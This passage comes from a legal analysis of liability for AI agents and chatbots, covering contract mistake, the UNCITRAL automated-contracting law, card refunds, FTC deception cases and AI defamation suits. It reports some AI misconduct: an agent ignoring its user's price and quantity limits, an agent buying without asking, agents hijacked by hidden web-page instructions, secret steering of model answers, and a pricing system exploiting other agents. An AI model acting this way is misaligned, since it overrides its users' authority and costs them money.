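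Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what had happened. On these facts, such a trader would obviously have thought the trades were a mistake, and Boonen's email showed that he had thought so himself. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He gave little weight to Quoine's carelessness, because the same breakdown could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Equity could also protect an innocent third party who had bought the bitcoin in the meantime.

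The majority thought it artificial to imagine humans reviewing trades that the parties had deliberately left to machines. The customers and B2C2 had not bargained for a chance to check the prices, and Quoine had promised that completed orders were final. This reasoning is strong in a market where professional firms write their own programs and can negotiate rules for cancelling freak trades, but much weaker for a consumer who uses an agent that somebody else built.

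### When nobody can predict the output

The majority's ruling binds lower courts in Singapore but applies only to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

The rule has two problems when applied to language models. First, the court's definition of "deterministic" does not capture what mattered in the case, which was that Boonen could explain the price of 10 bitcoin because he had chosen it. A developer can often configure a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same input, without knowing beforehand what that answer will be. Nobody at the developer chooses the price that the model will offer for a particular sofa.

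The second problem is that the rule could protect the wrong people. A shop's AI pricing system might learn by trial and error that some customers' agents misread a certain page layout and overpay. If no programmer intended this or knew about it, the shop could keep the money under the majority's test. The majority's rule about later knowledge would help only once the shop's staff noticed the pattern and left the system running. The legal scholars Low and Mik had raised a similar worry about the trial judgment, that the law of mistake might never apply to firms that trade by algorithm if nobody knows about a contract when it forms.

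Mance's test would work better with unpredictable systems because no one has to work out what a programmer was thinking. However, it only covers mistakes that would be obvious to a reasonable person, such as a price 250 times too high. It would not cover an unwanted purchase at a normal price.

Some lawyers doubt that the user of an unpredictable agent has agreed to anything. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. American courts may find this hard to accept, since section 14 expressly allows contracts that no individual knew about. Scholz's argument would also let users who gave the same vague instruction keep good bargains and disown bad ones.

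### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but the law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The text, published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Its rule that no contract is invalid merely because no human reviewed it is similar to section 14.

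Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify this person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. If a consumer sends an AI agent shopping, its purchases would therefore normally be attributed to the consumer, even if a company runs the software.

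Article 8 limits this rule. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. The article is optional because the drafters could not agree that every country needed it, and some thought it might interfere with existing law on mistake.

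Article 8 might have helped Quoine's customers, who could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. But B2C2 would have argued that it could not have known this while its staff were unaware of the trades, and the article does not make clear whether finding out the next morning is enough. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a person's state of mind when a machine acts for them, but left the question to judges. The disagreement between Menon and Mance would therefore remain open in a country that enacted the model law.

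It is unclear whether any country has enacted these provisions yet. Mauritius's *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, passed in May, recognises contracts between automated systems and lets people withdraw certain typing errors, but it has no rule on attribution or unexpected actions. Its wording closely follows a 2005 UNCITRAL convention, and the government still has to set a date for it to take effect. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model statute meant to make the newer UNCITRAL texts easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt. Adoption could take a long time, but it can spread widely. More than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

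### Four tickets instead of one

Suppose an American user gives an AI agent access to a saved credit card and tells it to buy one concert ticket for less than $400. The agent buys four tickets at $900 each. The seller had advertised the correct price, and its website processed the order automatically. The user then discovers a $3,600 charge.

There is probably a contract. Section 14 does not require a human on either side to have reviewed the order. The user would argue that the purchase should not be attributed to someone who had forbidden it. The seller would reply that the agent was the user's tool and that nobody had told the seller about the $400 limit. Even if a court treated the software like a human legal agent, the seller could rely on apparent authority, which arises when a principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe that the agent may act. An order from the user's account,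 with the user's card, could well be enough to establish that authority.

Section 10 probably does not help, because the user typed the right instruction and the agent made the error. The user could try to use the seller's argument against it by saying that a tool's error is the error of the person using it. But if the website displayed "four tickets, $3,600" before the final click, the seller had provided a chance to correct the order, although only software processed that page.

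The ordinary American law of mistake allows a court to cancel a contract over one side's serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. People often buy four concert tickets, and $900 was the real price, so the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. The user would probably also fail under both opinions in *Quoine* and under article 8. The result could change if the agent had written "one person, maximum $400" in a box on the order form, because the seller would then have had reason to know of the mistake, even if no employee read the message.

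Someone buying a flight would have more protection. If the agent booked directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US transport rules would normally let the user cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, unless the airline instead let customers hold a fare without paying.

### The agent provider's terms

The user might complain to the company that provides the agent. The agent ignored limits on both price and quantity, which is strong evidence that it did not work as promised, but the provider's terms may leave little to recover. If those terms cap liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is greater, a user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. If the user kept one ticket and resold the other three for $700 each, the evening would still have cost $1,500, or $1,100 over budget.

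A court might refuse to enforce such a limit if it were extremely unfair, and consumer protection law may override it. A negligence claim is less promising, because many states do not allow one for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. The UNCITRAL model law would not change any of this. According to the guide, the model law covers the relationship between buyer and seller and leaves the user's claims against the provider to other law.

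### Card and bank rules

The user may not be able to get the money back through the bank. The federal Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, so the user could recover $3,550 if the purchase qualified. The Act defines unauthorised use as use by another person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. The purchase may not meet that definition because the user gave the agent the card to buy tickets. It also would not qualify if the agent is merely a tool, because then no other person used the card.

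Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that a seller did not deliver as agreed, but this seller delivered what the agent ordered. The card network's dispute rules or the seller's refund policy might protect the cardholder more than the statute does.

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and the rules that implement it, known as Regulation E, cover debit cards and electronic bank transfers. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft usually loses no more than $50. However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to use it. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives a card to a relative or colleague bears the whole loss if that person spends more than the customer permitted.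 A bank would surely argue that the same rule applies to an AI agent that overspends. On that reading, reporting the problem would protect the user mainly against the agent's later purchases.

The user has a better argument if a criminal hijacked the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access through fraud. The bank could answer that the criminal never obtained the card or password and only misled software that already had them. Until a court or regulator resolves the point, customers cannot be sure that this protection covers hijacked agents.

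### Disputes and guidance so far

Agents have already bought things that their users did not approve. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs, and it had a dozen delivered for about $31 without asking him first. Few people would sue over that amount. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the best-known court case about a shopping agent, concerns access to Amazon's website, not whether a customer must pay for a purchase the agent got wrong.

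Most of the new guidance consists of model rules that are not legally binding. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes law reforms, adopted principles and model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. The institute had not approved this May 2026 draft. That summer, UNCITRAL told its staff to work with the institute on similar model terms, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (ICLRC, 2026), a report by observers at the meeting.

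Payment companies may solve part of the problem sooner by letting sellers see the limits a user has set. In September 2025, Google announced a payment protocol in which the user digitally signs an instruction, which can include a price limit, and the agent shows it to the seller when making a purchase. A seller that received a signed limit of $400 and still charged $3,600 would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know of the mistake.

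## When do regulators treat an AI product or its answers as consumer deception?

A shopper whose AI agent buys the wrong tickets may have no claim against the seller and only a small one against the agent's provider. A consumer protection regulator can sometimes act where the shopper can't, because it doesn't have to show that a particular person lost money or had a contract worth enforcing. In the United States, the FTC brings these cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Nearly all of its AI cases have concerned companies' claims about their products rather than the products' answers to users.

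### The tests for deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company breaches Section 5 if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC need not show that any particular consumer was deceived. This test is easier to meet than the one for negligent misrepresentation in the Air Canada case, where the customer had to prove carelessness, reliance and loss.

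Express claims are the simplest to challenge. The FTC presumes that they are material, and a company needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim about what its product can do, so a claim can be deceptive even if nobody has proved it false. Implied claims are harder to challenge. Sayyed (2026), who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood an implied claim, such as a survey, unless its meaning is reasonably clear from the advertisement. Exaggerated boasts that ordinary customers do not take seriously, known as puffery, are not deceptive.

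An act is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An act can be unfair even without a misleading statement. If a company promised nothing about its AI agent, and the agent regularly emptied users' bank accounts, the FTC could still call selling it unfair. But the FTC would have to show the injury and weigh it against the agent's benefits, so deception is usually the easier charge when a company has advertised something specific.

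### What companies claimed

In September 2024, the FTC announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, three involved deceptive business opportunities, an old kind of fraud. The best known of the other two was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an online legal service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. The FTC did not have to prove that any particular legal document was wrong. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence.

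In its case against Workado, the FTC alleged that a tool advertised as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than a coin toss. Workado had also said that it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) recounts the FTC's allegation that the underlying model was trained mainly to classify academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making unsupported claims but does not require it to pay anything.

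In the "Active Listening" case, the FTC alleged that the advertised technology did not exist. Cox Media Group and two smaller companies, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold advertisers an AI service that supposedly picked up conversations near people's phones and other devices and used them to target local advertisements. They also claimed that people had consented to this. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies simply bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a much higher price. Under the proposed orders, Cox would pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. The FTC only had to show that the companies had misled people about what they were selling, although a service that really listened to people without their consent would have raised serious privacy questions.

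Air AI sold business opportunities built around conversational AI. The FTC accused it of misleading entrepreneurs and small businesses about how much they would earn, how well the technology performed and whether they could get their money back. The proposed order would ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and impose an $18 million judgment, but suspend all but $50,000 of it. FBA Machine, one of the Operation AI Comply companies, allegedly took more than $15 million from customers by guaranteeing income from online shops run with AI software. Its proposed settlement includes a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because the defendants could not afford the full amount.

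These amounts are a poor guide to how serious each deception was. The Supreme Court's *AMG* decision took away the FTC's main route to refunds. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency told senators that the Court had read the law correctly and that Congress could restore the power. The FTC can still seek refunds when a company breaks certain rules, such as those on telemarketing and business opportunities. This helps explain why income schemes lead to the largest judgments, while a company that exaggerates the accuracy of its software may pay nothing.

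### Why few cases concern what the AI said

Inside Privacy (2026), a legal blog, also found that the FTC's earlier AI initiatives had largely concerned claims about what AI could do. An advertisement is public and clearly the company's own statement, whereas a chatbot's answer may exist only in one customer's chat history, and the next customer who asks the same question may get a different answer.

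The deception test can still cover chatbot answers. Suppose an American clinic's chatbot invented specialist titles for its doctors, as Aesthetify's did in Germany. The FTC could treat the answer as the clinic's own misleading claim about something patients care about, without having to find a patient who had booked because of it. The FTC is also studying companion chatbots, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, expects the results to inform enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

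### Rytr and its fake reviews

The FTC's case against Rytr, the fifth company in Operation AI Comply, was about what its product wrote, not exaggerated claims like DoNotPay's. Rytr sells a writing assistant for text such as marketing copy and product descriptions, and one of its tools wrote customer reviews. The FTC alleged that this tool needed very little input to produce detailed, genuine-sounding reviews, which included specific facts the user had not supplied. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC also alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people post fake ones.

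In its complaint, the FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and that offering the tool was unfair. The first charge rests on a long-standing theory that a supplier can be liable for equipping someone else to mislead the public. Rytr admitted nothing, but agreed not to offer any service dedicated to, or advertised for, generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the final order on 16 December 2024, with its two Republican commissioners, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissenting.

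Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, because someone could use any of them to produce a false advertisement. He thought banning an AI tool because of what a customer might do with it would turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers".

President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review its orders and try to change or remove any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, voted to set aside the Rytr order. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* describes this as the first FTC action to rely expressly on the new AI policy.

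The commissioners gave legal reasons as well. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they identified three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

- It supplies deceptive marketing material, which a seller then uses on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

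They found that the complaint fitted none of these. It did not allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself, and it acknowledged that customers could use the tool honestly to produce a first draft for editing. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated very large numbers of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew or should have known that users were deceiving people. The unfairness charge failed for similar reasons. The complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers, and it gave no evidence for its claim that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

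The commissioners were right about the gaps in the evidence, but the comparison with pencils is less convincing. A tool that invents first-hand experiences its user never mentioned, such as the details of a hotel stay, helps write the lie in a way that a pencil does not. It is also hard to think of an honest customer who needs thousands of reviews. Investigators could have compared Rytr's records with online reviews, or looked for staff messages about what heavy users were doing. Such evidence might have satisfied the third condition on the commissioners' list.

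For now, a developer does not break Section 5 of the FTC Act merely because customers could misuse its tool. The legal risk is much larger if the tool has no honest purpose, or if the developer keeps serving customers after learning that they use it to deceive people. People who post fake reviews are still liable. A separate 2024 FTC rule bans fake reviews, including those written by AI, and allows civil penalties.

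This gives developers a reason not to monitor users closely, since monitoring makes them more likely to discover misuse and become liable for ignoring it. A company that doesn't monitor can claim it never knew, but the phrase "reason to know" limits this defence because obvious warning signs can be enough, even without actual knowledge.

The decision also has little legal authority. Rytr agreed to it, so nobody defended the old order and no court examined either side's reasoning. Parker Poe warns that a future commission could disagree and bring cases over past conduct.

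### Wrong answers and hidden steering

The FTC came closer to regulating AI answers themselves on 1 July 2026, when it proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposed statement for comment (FTC, 2026).

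AI companies advertise their systems as tools for solving problems, with phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner". The FTC reasons that, by doing so, they tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Customers therefore expect accurate answers. A company that deliberately steers its system towards another objective without telling customers is probably misleading them, whatever its motive.

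According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC does not treat hallucinations caused by technological limits as a Section 5 problem in themselves, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how often they happen.

Under this approach, a chatbot's recommendation of a bad mattress would not be deceptive just because the chatbot misunderstood the reviews. The same recommendation could be deceptive if the developer had secretly trained the chatbot to favour a manufacturer that was paying for recommendations, because the user would be getting an advertisement after asking for advice.

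The FTC's examples are mostly political. It suggests that a company might secretly train a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". It also thinks Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act could make AI companies liable when their customers use outputs in ways that discriminate. The FTC warns that a developer that changes its system's answers to avoid this liability could deceive users, that complying with state law would be no defence, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

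A company can avoid the problem by clearly telling users that its system puts other objectives ahead of the ones they would expect. A line buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single warning might not be either if later marketing gave the opposite impression. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be adequate.

The disclosure option weakens the FTC's argument about state law. As Sayyed observes, a company could adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law and tell users it had done so. It would then comply with both state and federal law, and a court would have little reason to find a conflict between them.

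It is also unclear how the FTC would treat a business whose chatbot hallucinates about the business's own goods. The proposal mainly targets companies that market AI systems, and its lenience towards technical errors makes sense for a general chatbot because nobody can make one fully accurate. But a shop whose chatbot gives a made-up refund policy is making a false claim about a sale, and Section 5 does not normally excuse such a claim for being accidental.

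### Free speech and the missing evidence

According to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, the proposal drew more than 300 comments, mostly from critics across the political spectrum. Many of these critics relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US.

The government has considerable freedom to punish misleading advertisements. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) argues that the FTC's traditional authority over advertising covers speech that only proposes a sale, which gets less constitutional protection than other speech. A chatbot's answer about the causes of a war does not propose a sale, even if the user pays for the service.

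In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that steering a model is a form of editing. He cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what content to present as protected speech. He also notes that the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, said that a challenge would have meant evaluating the news itself, a task for the public rather than a government agency.

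Sayyed is more cautious, noting that *Moody* did not decide whether training an AI model is protected and that Justice Amy Coney Barrett described a related question about AI as open. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was also unwilling, at an early stage, to accept that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The First Amendment argument against the FTC is therefore serious but untested.

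Sayyed's criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. Much of the marketing that the FTC quotes looks like puffery, and the agency offers no survey showing that customers take it as a promise about how companies train their models. It does cite a finding that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. That may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the developer's objectives. Sayyed adds that the FTC bases its central claim, that companies secretly distort facts, on a single news report about one employee's remarks.

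The proposal also treats similar kinds of steering differently. It exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, although a user who is unexpectedly refused also doesn't get what they asked for. CyberScoop found that the footnotes cite the AI developer Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of bias, but do not discuss Elon Musk's publicly admitted interventions in the answers of his company's chatbot, Grok.

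Some groups wanted the FTC to adopt the policy. The conservative organisation America First Legal urged it to do so in full, arguing that customers who buy a model advertised as useful and reliable do not expect it to favour liberal positions. Two members of Congress, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Michael Lawler, asked for assurance that companies could still prevent discrimination and stereotypes.

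The FTC does not appear to have answered the free speech objections publicly. Arnold & Porter expects it to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements rather than editorial judgment. That reply would be strong against a company that advertised its chatbot as politically neutral and secretly trained it not to be, because the FTC could prove the case from the advertisement and the training instructions. It would be much weaker if the company had promised only a "thinking partner" in a slogan, because the FTC would have to decide the best answer to a political question before it could show that the company had departed from it.

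Comments closed on 31 July 2026. DiResta still described the document as a proposal on 19 August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC intends to enforce the law, and it would not bind courts.

### A hallucination rate in Texas

Texas had already brought a case over how often an AI system makes things up. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated under the state's consumer protection statute and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

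Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. The settlement runs for five years. If Pieces advertises a figure describing its AI products' output, it must explain what the figure means and how Pieces calculated it, or have an independent auditor check it. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

A rate this low is difficult to establish. Reviewers would need to check about 300,000 typical summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. The result would also depend on which errors they counted as severe. No court decided whether the Pieces figures were wrong, so the case mainly shows how a regulator can act on a misleading safety statistic without first finding a patient harmed by the product. The FTC's treatment of hallucinations in 2026 would support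 a similar case under federal law.

### British guidance on AI agents

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. According to the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent says and does, much as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The CMA therefore advises businesses to check that their agents follow consumer law, monitor them and correct problems quickly.

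British law already prohibits misleading commercial practices, under a test much like the one the Hamm court applied to Aesthetify, so the guidance creates no new duties. If an AI agent wrongly tells customers they have no right to a refund, the business could be in breach even though no employee wrote the message. Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot would fail under this approach too.

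Unlike the FTC, the CMA can normally fine a business for a first breach. Since April 2025, it has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, subject to appeal. However, Ferguson's view on who is responsible for an agent is similar to the CMA's. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that in September 2026 Ferguson objected to language that treats AI agents as independent of the companies behind them. The FTC has since begun investigating AI laboratories over incidents involving their agents.

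## Who answers when a chatbot says something false about a person?

A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it, so contract and consumer protection law, which mostly help buyers and users, may not help them. The traditional remedy is to sue for defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. In Europe, they can also complain to a privacy regulator about inaccurate personal data. No American jury appears to have awarded damages for defamation over AI output so far, but German courts have ordered companies to stop such statements.

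### What a claimant has to prove in the United States

The details vary by state, but a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault, and caused harm. Courts developed these requirements for human authors. According to the law firm Benesch, in most of the recent AI cases a chatbot produced a biography or summary that accused a real person of something serious and cited either no source or an invented one.

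A sentence states a fact if a reasonable reader would understand it that way, so a developer can't escape liability merely because its model has no beliefs. But the developer can argue that reasonable readers know chatbots make things up and don't take their answers as fact.

In defamation law, publication means communication to at least one person other than the claimant. Someone defamed by a newspaper can show this by producing a copy, but someone defamed in a chatbot's private answers may not know who received them or what they said. Asking the chatbot about yourself and saving the answer doesn't prove that anyone else saw it.

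Fault is the hardest element of defamation to apply to chatbots. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. Private individuals normally need to prove only negligence. After a newspaper prints a false story, lawyers can question the reporter and read their notes. But nobody at an AI developer normally reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so it is hard to find a person who knew it was false.

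Courts sometimes presume harm from a serious accusation, such as a false claim that someone committed a crime. Otherwise the claimant needs evidence of harm, and a chatbot's answer may have caused none if only one sceptical user read it.

### The reader who did not believe it

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, though he had nothing to do with the lawsuit (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

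Riehl had good reasons to doubt the answer. ChatGPT had first told him that it could not open the link he supplied, according to the ABA Journal. He had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He also knew that the model's information predated the lawsuit. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. Within about 90 minutes, Riehl established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

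Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, where a libel counts as published once a single other person receives it. Judge Tracie Cason at first refused to dismiss the claim and gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to resolve. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three reasons for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

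Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. She relied on both the warnings and what Riehl already knew. The think tank AEI notes that OpenAI told users in its terms not to treat its output as "a sole source of truth".

She also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters argued that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason said this would be "strict liability, not negligence", because a developer would then be liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and he had none. He was also a public figure, whose radio programme by his own account drew 1.2 million people for each 15-minute segment, so he had to prove actual malice, which he could not do. OpenAI's expert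 testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters called no one to contradict this.

The third reason was the lack of harm. Walters admitted under oath that he had lost nothing and was not seeking compensation for a loss. He could not get punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The decision comes from a trial court and binds no other judge. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman thought the claim so weak that lawyers could learn only a little from its failure. He pointed out that if warnings are always enough, no lawsuit of this kind can succeed. Cason did not go that far, since she was considering a reader who knew the subject and distrusted the answer. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant might see the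 same warning, yet believe a false answer that the applicant was convicted of theft and hire someone else.

An older objection to relying on warnings is that a newspaper could not avoid liability by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories might be false. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has compared AI developers' warnings to such a notice, since the same companies advertise their models as useful sources of information. Goldman's concern about the negligence ruling was that a leading developer like OpenAI will nearly always meet a standard of care based on industry practice, because its own practice largely sets that standard.

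### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October that year. They included claims that he had sexually assaulted a minor, abused a fictitious ex-wife, taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and shot a man in the leg. Google did not contend that any of the statements were true. Starbuck had sued Meta six months earlier over a similar falsehood about the Capitol attack but later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

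In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss Starbuck's defamation claim. Google had argued that his complaint did not adequately allege publication, actual malice or harm. The judge did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted that it can for this motion only.

To show publication, Starbuck described two people who had approached him about answers they had received from Google's AI, one of whom believed that Starbuck had been at the Capitol. He also relied on a reply from the AI according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was accusing its AI of constant falsehoods while asking the court to believe this one answer. Adams thought the figure might be accurate, which was enough at this stage because Delaware judges dismiss a claim only if it could not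 conceivably succeed. That test is even easier for claimants than the one in federal courts.

On harm, she accepted Starbuck's account of his distress, including his fear that someone would attack him or his family because of the accusations.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it, mainly because Cason had ruled after seeing the evidence. The Delaware court did not yet have Google's warnings in evidence, so Adams could not tell what they said or who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement. If other courts follow Delaware on this point, a reader's doubts will matter less than they did in Georgia, although Google can still argue that no reasonable reader would have believed its AI.

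The ruling is only a modest victory for Starbuck, because Walters also survived a motion to dismiss before his claim failed on the evidence.

### Can earlier complaints prove fault?

Starbuck argues that Google was at fault because he had told it about the false statements. In December 2023 he complained on X about false statements from Bard, which Google later merged into its Gemini chatbot. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He complained publicly again on 22 February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit came after those letters.

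Neither side had shown the judge the letters, but Adams thought it possible that they had identified the same falsehoods, that the responsible people at Google had read them, and that those people had done nothing. A refusal to correct a known error can be evidence of actual malice. Starbuck will have to prove all of this later. He will need to show what particular people knew, because a court cannot add together the knowledge of everyone in a company. His evidence must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than civil claims normally require. A letter to Google's lawyers may not prove what its engineers knew, although Adams would not assume that the lawyers had no part in policing the output.

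Complaints about a chatbot are also harder to use as proof of knowledge than complaints about an article. A newspaper that reprints a story after receiving proof that it is false knows it is publishing a falsehood. A language model can generate a different false accusation each time, and Google would not know from a complaint about a false link to a white supremacist that its AI was going to make up a shooting. Starbuck can reply that, after enough complaints, Google knew its products kept making up crimes about him and could have blocked those statements.

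Developers can block a chatbot from printing a particular name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer instead of printing certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false answer. Such a filter is crude because it also suppresses accurate information and affects everyone with the same name, but its existence makes it harder for a developer to claim that it could do nothing.

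### Can a chatbot's own replies prove fault?

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to harm people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google suggested that someone had manipulated the AI into producing that statement. Adams called Starbuck's theory sensational, but would not rule out at this stage that the AI could examine its own design and report it accurately.

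This "admission" is much weaker evidence than the letters. A language model produces text about itself the same way it produces text about Starbuck, and a user can often get a confession by asking leading questions. There is also no reason to think a chatbot can count how many people received a false statement unless Google has connected it to records of who received it. Server logs would be better evidence of who received the statements, and training instructions or staff messages could show whether anyone intended them. If Starbuck finds nothing there, the chatbot's replies are very unlikely to satisfy the "clear and convincing" standard.

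### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor suing Google, may have a stronger claim than either Walters or Starbuck. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. No government had ever sued Wolf River, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

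If Wolf River proves these facts, it will have shown that readers believed the statement and that it lost contracts as a result. A local contractor is also much less likely than a radio host or a political activist to count as a public figure, and if it isn't one, negligence would be enough. Wolf River would still need evidence of what a careful developer would have done, such as checking a claim about a lawsuit against the linked sources before displaying it.

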